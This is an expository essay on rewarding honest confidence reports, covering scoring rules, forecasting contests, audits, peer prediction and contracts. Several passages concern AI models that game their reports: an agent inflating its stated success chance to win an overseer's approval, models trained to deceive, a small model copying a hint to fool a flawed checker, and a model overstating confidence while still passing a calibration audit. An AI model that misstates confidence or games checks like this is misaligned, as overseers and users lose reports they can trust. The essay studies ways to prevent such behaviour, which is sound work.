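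Penalties can also be too high for a model to learn from. With a penalty of 20 on the logic puzzles, the model ended up abstaining on everything. It should have answered whenever it was more than 95% likely to be right, but few puzzles would have met that standard early in training. Once a model stops answering, it gets no more rewards for right answers. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point, but on only 10% later in training.

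The pattern also held on medical questions, including a test that the model had not trained on. The main drawback is that each penalty needs its own specialist model. When the researchers trained one model to adjust to the penalty stated in each question, it became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did worse than the specialists. In principle, a model that reports calibrated confidence avoids the need for separate models, because each user can apply their own threshold. But in Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, a model with a reward like Damani and colleagues' scored lower than the specialists wherever errors carried a penalty.

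### When the report also wins approval

All these rewards make honest confidence the best reply only if the model gains nothing else from stating high confidence. That condition fails when someone uses the stated confidence to decide whether to let the model act.

Boutilier gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster who gets a small kickback from the hall's owner if it moves. Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony if the forecast is above 50% and pays the forecaster by Brier's rule, and the kickback is worth 0.09 in the same units. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 45%, saying 51% lowers her expected pay by 0.0036 but earns her the 0.09 kickback. The mayor can restore honesty by deducting 0.09 from the forecaster's pay whenever the ceremony moves, so that the forecaster no longer cares where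 it takes place. To do this, the mayor has to know what the move is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows this only roughly, she can't guarantee honesty, but Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecast will stray from the forecaster's belief.

Often nobody can make such a deduction. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an AI agent that reports its chance of completing a task and wants permission to act on its own. The overseer can't change how the agent is scored and can decide only which reports to approve. The agent's payoff is

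γ × (chance of approval) − β(r − p)²

where p is its true chance of success, r is its report, γ is the value it puts on approval (the prize) and β is the weight it gives to accuracy.

Suppose the overseer gains from approval only if the chance of success is above 50%, and γ/β is 0.09. If he approves every report of 50% or more, an agent with a true chance of 20% can just afford to claim 50%, because the lie costs 0.3² = 0.09. He would then approve every agent above 20%. He should instead set the bar at

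break-even probability + √(γ/β) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8

An agent with a chance of 50% is now indifferent between telling the truth and claiming 80%. Agents below 50% would lose more by lying than they would gain from approval, so they report honestly and the overseer turns them down. Agents between 50% and 80% claim 80%, and agents above 80% tell the truth. The overseer approves exactly the agents he would approve if he knew their true chances.

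The reports are still inflated. Agents with a 60% chance of success and agents with a 75% chance both say 80%. If agents' true chances are spread evenly, those who say 80% succeed only 65% of the time. This doesn't hurt the overseer, who needs only a yes or a no, but it would mislead anyone who treated the figure as the true chance of success, for example to decide how much insurance to buy.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no overseer can get both honest reports and perfect selection when agents value approval. If the chance of approval equaled the stated confidence, every agent would add 4.5 percentage points to its report, except very near certainty, and readers could subtract them. But an agent with a 30% chance of success would win approval about a third of the time. Perfect selection requires a steeper rule. In this example, the chance of approval can rise in a straight line from zero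 at a report of 65% to certainty at 80%, but no more gradually.

The same method works for every strictly proper score. The overseer sets the bar at the report where an agent at the break-even point would lose as much by lying as it would gain from approval. With the logarithmic score and the same ratio of 0.09, the bar is about 70%. The bar doesn't depend on how many weak agents there are.

Whether the method works depends on how much approval is worth to the agents. If the true ratio were 0.16, agents with a 40% chance would get past the bar at 80%. Under Brier's rule, the method also fails once the ratio exceeds 0.25 in this example, because some agents with less than a 50% chance can then gain by claiming certainty. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because its penalty for a false claim of certainty is unlimited and so outweighs any prize. That penalty is useful here, though it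 makes the score dangerous as a training reward.

These results are theory, and they assume that every report eventually receives its score, even when the overseer has refused permission.

### Contests that reward honesty

In a contest, too, forecasters care more about where they place than about the score itself. This distorts forecasts in practice as well as in theory. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

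Scoring forecasters on more events doesn't always make them report honestly. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) analyses contests in which the forecaster with the highest total score over many events wins. In some conditions forecasters report close to what they believe, but in others they misreport in equilibrium however many events there are.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't make honesty strictly the best choice in every case unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Without a random draw, a contest has only a few possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some changes to her report make no difference to whether she wins. Their solution is a lottery in which each of n forecasters wins with probability

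1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here the score is one minus the Brier loss. A forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to her own score, so she maximizes that chance by reporting what she believes. In the earlier example, two merger advisers both believed 60%, and an adviser who raised her report to 90% increased her chance of being hired from 50% to 60%. In the lottery, the same change lowers her chance from 50% to 45.5%.

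The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. Her chance of winning among n advisers can never exceed 2/n, even if she is always right and everyone else is always wrong. With ten advisers, one whose Brier loss averages 0.16 while the others average 0.20 wins 10.4% of the time, barely more than the 10% she would get if the client picked at random.

The organiser can do better by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but it rises slowly. With the 344 questions of the geopolitical tournament, the best of these ten advisers would finish ahead of any particular rival only about 57% of the time.

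Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, show that the number of questions this method needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. Going from 100 forecasters to 1,000 multiplies it by about 15. They propose giving up a little honesty in return for a faster result. One version of their method draws the winner with probabilities proportional to

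e^(η × total score)

where a smaller η makes the draw more random. A forecaster can still gain by misreporting, but never by straying more than 4η from her belief. The number of questions needed now grows only with the logarithm of the field, so going from 100 forecasters to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1.5.

If η is 0.01, forecasters report probabilities within four percentage points of what they believe. The best of the ten advisers would then win about 11% of the time after 344 questions and about 86% after 10,000. To pick the best adviser reliably, this contest also needs far more questions than most clients will ever have.

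Honest forecasts are even harder to reward when the questions are related. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a hidden common cause sets the probability of every event to 25% or to 75%, with equal chance. The right forecast beforehand is 50% for every event, but if one rival forecasts 25% throughout and another forecasts 75%, one of them will look better than the honest forecaster. The paper's guarantee still holds if each event is closely tied to a limited number of others, but ten times as many ties require a hundred times as many questions.

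*WOMAC* (2025) removes some of the luck from the scores. Its organiser estimates each event's true probability from all the experts' predictions, then compares each forecast with that estimate instead of with the outcome alone. If he knew the true probabilities, honest reporting would be an equilibrium under a wide range of beliefs. But he has only the estimate, and if most of the experts share a mistake, the estimate will probably contain it too.

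## What can contracts and institutions do when outcomes arrive late or go unchecked?

Contracts can discourage misreporting even when most claims go unchecked, but nearly all of them depend on someone eventually learning the truth about some claims. A client can pay for success, decide whether to hire an adviser based on one well-timed prediction, or audit a random sample of answers. If nobody will ever learn the truth, the client can pay experts according to how their reports compare with each other's, but that can't correct a mistake they all share.

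Developers have tried peer-based rewards, audits and separate rewards for stated confidence, mostly on small language models. Warranties and liability for a model's stated confidence are still proposals.

### Paying for success

The simplest outcome-based contract pays the merger adviser a bonus if she recommends a bid and the authority approves it. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, show how such a bonus can offset excess caution. If she advises against bidding, the client never learns what the authority would have decided, so her reputation stays the same. If he bids on her advice, her reputation gains G from an approval and loses L from a refusal. With a bonus of B for success, she recommends the bid only if the chance of approval is at least

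L / (G + L + B)

Suppose an adviser gains 10 from an approval and loses 30 from a refusal. Without a bonus, she needs at least a 75% chance of approval before she will recommend a bid. If she believes the chance is 60%, she will tell the client not to bid, even if he would gladly accept those odds. A bonus of 20 for approval lowers the chance she needs to 50%. In this model, senior experts might be the most cautious because they have more to lose from a refusal. A respected adviser who would lose 50 instead of 30 needs an 83% chance without a bonus.

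Adding an approval committee doesn't change the adviser's threshold for giving risky advice. It makes the client less likely to act on that advice, which reduces the adviser's possible gains and losses in the same proportion.

A bonus can easily be too large. In the example, a bonus of 110 would lead the adviser to recommend bids with only a 20% chance of success. The client can't set the right amount without knowing how much the adviser values her reputation. The formula also holds G and L fixed, although clients who know about the bonus may judge a refusal differently. If the adviser already exaggerates, any success bonus makes the problem worse. It also gives her no reason to say how sure she is, because she earns the same for a successful bid whether she called it likely or certain.

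Apart from a bonus, the client's own effort can affect what an adviser is willing to say. Lukyanov and Vlasova show this in *Endogenous Vindication*, a revision of a paper they first circulated in 2025. Suppose half the advisers are strong and half are weak. When a strong adviser endorses a merger, the case for it is sound 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a weak one. A sound case still needs good lawyers to win approval, and an unsound one always fails. The client starts with a 50% belief that his adviser is strong, and the table shows how the outcome changes it.

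| Chance that the lawyers win a sound case | Belief after approval | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 44% |
| 90% | 60% | 29% |

When the lawyers are better, the client has less reason to blame them if a merger is refused, so a refusal hurts the adviser more. If good legal work becomes cheaper, the client will buy more of it, and an adviser who fears for her future income may stop endorsing mergers altogether. The client then loses a deal that had become more likely to succeed. Lowering a fixed cost, such as a filing fee, can't have this effect because it doesn't change how hard the lawyers work.

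Lukyanov and Vlasova model an adviser who can withhold a favourable finding but can't invent one, so she distorts her advice by staying silent rather than by exaggerating. They prove that this silence can occur, but not that it is common. Occasional public reports about her other work would eventually reveal her ability, but the client wouldn't recover what he lost while he waited.

### How to fake a track record

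A client who has seen many outcomes can check an adviser's calibration, but an ignorant forecaster can pass that test by randomising. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, explain this by treating forecasting as a game against Nature. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can lose badly, because Nature could send rain whenever she gives it less than a 50% chance and keep the day dry whenever she gives it more. If she randomises, Nature can't anticipate her forecast.

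She can randomise using only her past record. Suppose it has rained on slightly more than 60% of the days when she said 60%, and on slightly less than 61% of the days when she said 61%. She picks one of these two figures at random, with odds that balance the two errors. If it rains, her record at 61% improves and her record at 60% gets worse. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. Over a long period her errors nearly cancel, whatever the weather does.

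In theory, adding more tests doesn't solve the problem. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the calibration tests can pass infinitely many of them at once. She can even pass every test that a computer could run, although no computer could carry out the method she would need. Comparing her Brier score with an informed rival's would still show that she knows less, because she can't tell wet days from dry ones.

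Informed advisers can exploit calibration tests too. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) proves that an expert who has to pass such a test can, in the long run, make her forecasts less spread out than her true beliefs but not more. This lets her be vague without overstating her confidence on average. Suppose half of a client's possible mergers have an 80% chance of approval and half have a 30% chance, and he bids whenever he is told the chance is at least 50%. An adviser who earns a fee on every bid can say 55% each time. She is perfectly calibrated, because 55% is the average approval rate, and he bids on every merger, including those with a 30% chance.

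### One prediction at the right time

Sometimes a client has to judge a forecaster on a single event. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) consider a politician who follows a pollster's forecasts through one election before deciding whether to hire him for the next. A good pollster's evidence tends to keep favoring the same candidate, so if the politician could see that evidence, she would look for consistency as well as accuracy. But she sees only the pollster's reports, which he can always make consistent.

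Under the best fixed hiring rule, the politician therefore ignores consistency. She asks for one prediction on a date she has chosen in advance and hires the pollster only if it proves right. He then does best by naming the candidate he thinks more likely to win.

The choice of date matters because even weak pollsters know who will win by the end of a campaign. In the table, each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time for a strong pollster and 60% for a weak one.

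| Pieces of evidence before the prediction | Strong pollster is right | Weak pollster is right | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 85% | 15 |

With these numbers, five pieces of evidence best separate strong pollsters from weak ones. Even so, if half of all pollsters are strong, only 58% of those the politician hires will be strong. The rule also doesn't show her how sure a pollster is, because he gives the same answer whether he is 51% or 99% sure. Deb and colleagues show that hiring partly at random can sometimes improve the screening. But if the politician never learns who won, no rule can help her screen pollsters, since weak ones can report whatever strong ones would.

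### When nobody will learn the truth

Some questions never get a clear outcome. A client may want to know whether a past merger raised prices, for example, when nobody can observe what prices would have been without it. *Peer prediction* pays each expert according to how her report relates to the reports of others. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, describe a version called the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Her answer earns

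log(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second payment rewards her for predicting the shares accurately. An answer therefore earns most when it is more common than the group expected.

Suppose the client asks a large group of economists about the merger. They all know that either 90% or 50% of the group has evidence that prices rose, and that the two cases are equally likely. An economist with evidence for "no" thinks the 50% case is much more likely, but still expects about 57% of the group to say "yes". If the client paid her for agreeing with the majority, she would say "yes" too. Under the truth serum, if the others are honest, she expects her answer to earn 0.20 if she says "no" and −0.19 if she says "yes". The economists with evidence for "yes" underestimate how many people share her view, so "no" will probably be more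 common than the group predicts.

This removes a reason to herd, but it rewards experts for reporting what they believe, even if it is false. Honest answers will be wrong if most of the evidence is misleading, and a sincerely overconfident expert has no reason to become less confident. The group could also earn just as much if everyone reported the opposite of what they believed.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train language models to be less sycophantic. In place of experts, they used 64 answers from one small model, SmolLM3-3B, to the same true-or-false question, which came with a user's opinion. With this training, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers reduced sycophancy by about as much, so the truth serum provided most of that benefit without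 an answer key.

But the final test had only 100 questions, and three of the four other models tested barely improved. In two runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. The method also used about 80 times as much computing as ordinary training on labelled examples.

The theory may not explain why the method worked. Rewarding only the predictions also reduced sycophancy, although in theory that reward doesn't depend on the answer. A related method with a stronger theoretical guarantee failed. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect instead that the extra reward for rare answers discouraged agreement with the user.

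Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. The idea is that someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but not the reverse. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on these scores, using a predicting model about a sixtieth its size. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Small models used as ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The theoretical guarantee covers a model that lies on its own, but not several that collude.

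Language models often make the same mistakes, even without colluding. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. Buying models from several companies may not help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* finds that the errors of models used as judges are about as similar across companies as within one.

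New evidence seems to help more than extra opinions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), models' unanimous answers to medical questions were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three tests and 79% of the time on the hardest one. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of the unanimous answers in one comparison. Showing them documents with counter-evidence overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers on those three tests and only 3% to 6% of the right ones.

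### Auditing a sample of answers

A developer who can find the truth with some effort or expense doesn't need to check every answer. If she scores a random tenth of the answers and multiplies each score by ten, each answer's expected reward is the same as if she checked them all. A human adviser might be unable to pay a fine ten times as large. That limit doesn't apply to a model in training, although rare and extreme rewards make learning less stable.

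Which answers get audited also matters. Cheng and Reshidi showed that a company may do best with a sycophantic model if users check only what surprises them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs (2026)* makes a similar point about the reasons models give for their answers. When checks are partial and noisy, incentives depend on the audit policy as well as the scoring rule.

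*Verifier Errors in RLVR (2026)* tested audits on a very small model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. An automatic checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the reward but reduced the number of correct answers. When the researchers added audits, the model gave more correct answers and copied the hint less often, even at an audit rate of 25%. The task was artificial and didn't involve stated confidence, but the result suggests that occasional checks can correct a flawed reward.

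Audits are also practical for large services, because the number needed doesn't grow with the number of users. *IMMACULATE (2026)* calculates this for a different kind of cheating, in which a provider doesn't run the model as promised. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and auditing one of those requests has only a 1% chance of detecting the cheating, about 3,000 random audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider. Large overconfidence is easier to detect than slight overconfidence. Checking 100 answers given with 90% confidence will clearly show the problem if the model is right 60% of the time, but will usually miss it if the model is right 85% of the time.

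An audit works only when someone can already find out whether a claim is true. A lawyer can check today whether a case cited by a model exists, but not whether the authority will approve next year's merger.

### Late ratings and separate rewards

For questions like the merger, a developer could wait for the outcome before collecting a rating. Training on such ratings worked well in the earlier shopping experiment, but those ratings came from another model. Real users' ratings would arrive late. Some users would never return to give one, and others wouldn't know whether to blame the advice or their own decision.

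Even a rating given after the outcome is known can reward overconfidence, because the user may judge a forecast by how close it came to what happened. A model whose estimate is 60% would then get the best average rating by forecasting 100%, as with the plain-distance penalty described earlier. It would be safer to ask the user only what happened and apply Brier's rule to the model's original forecast.

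For questions with known answers, developers can reward accuracy and stated confidence separately. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence figure that follows. This should remove the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer, because the answer gets no reward for being easy to predict. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems.

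| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 37 |
| One reward for correctness and Brier score | 56.5% | 14 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 13 |

The gain in accuracy over the first row comes partly from the format. The model trained only for correctness was right 60.4% of the time when it didn't have to state its confidence. Separating the rewards therefore seems to preserve accuracy rather than improve it.

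The confidence reward itself isn't proper. It uses the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of whether this answer was right and the share of the model's attempts at the same question that were right. Suppose the weights are equal and 60% of the attempts are right. The target is then 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by stating 80% confidence. If the reward used the squared difference, the model would do best by stating 60%.

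OpenAI's work on training models to confess uses a similar idea. If a confession can't lower the reward for the answer, the model loses nothing by making one. But the developer still has to check whether confessions are true. A grader that rewarded every admission of doubt would teach the model to express doubt about everything, and a grader that never checked them would reward whichever confession sounded most sincere.

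### Warranties and liability

A warranty would make an adviser pay for being wrong. Suppose the merger adviser sells the client a promise to pay him 100 if the authority refuses the deal, at a price that matches her stated confidence. If she says approval is 90% likely, he pays 10 for the promise. If she believes it is only 60% likely, she expects to pay out 40 and lose 30 overall. But she would expect to gain by saying 30% and charging 70, if he were willing to pay that much. A warranty can therefore turn an incentive to overstate confidence into an incentive to understate it, unless the client can compare prices or refuse to buy.

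Legal liability can also make advisers too cautious. An adviser who earns a fee of 1 and owes damages of 5 whenever her advice proves wrong should turn down any case in which she is less than 80% sure. Damages that are the same whether she said 60% or 99% give her no reason to state her confidence honestly. The client also has to show that the advice caused his loss, and one bad outcome is weak evidence that an adviser who said 90% was overconfident.

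A company that buys thousands of answers from an AI supplier could avoid this last difficulty by writing calibration into the contract. For example, the supplier might owe a refund if, in a random audit of 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, fewer than 880 were right. A supplier whose model was right 90% of the time would owe the refund through bad luck in less than 2% of audits, while one whose model was right only 85% of the time would almost always owe it.

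Under this contract, a model could still claim 90% confidence in the merger when its own estimate was 60%, as long as it also claimed 90% for three answers it was certain of. The four answers would be right 90% of the time on average, so the supplier would pass the audit. Basing the refund on the average Brier score would prevent this, because each misstated probability would then worsen the expected score.
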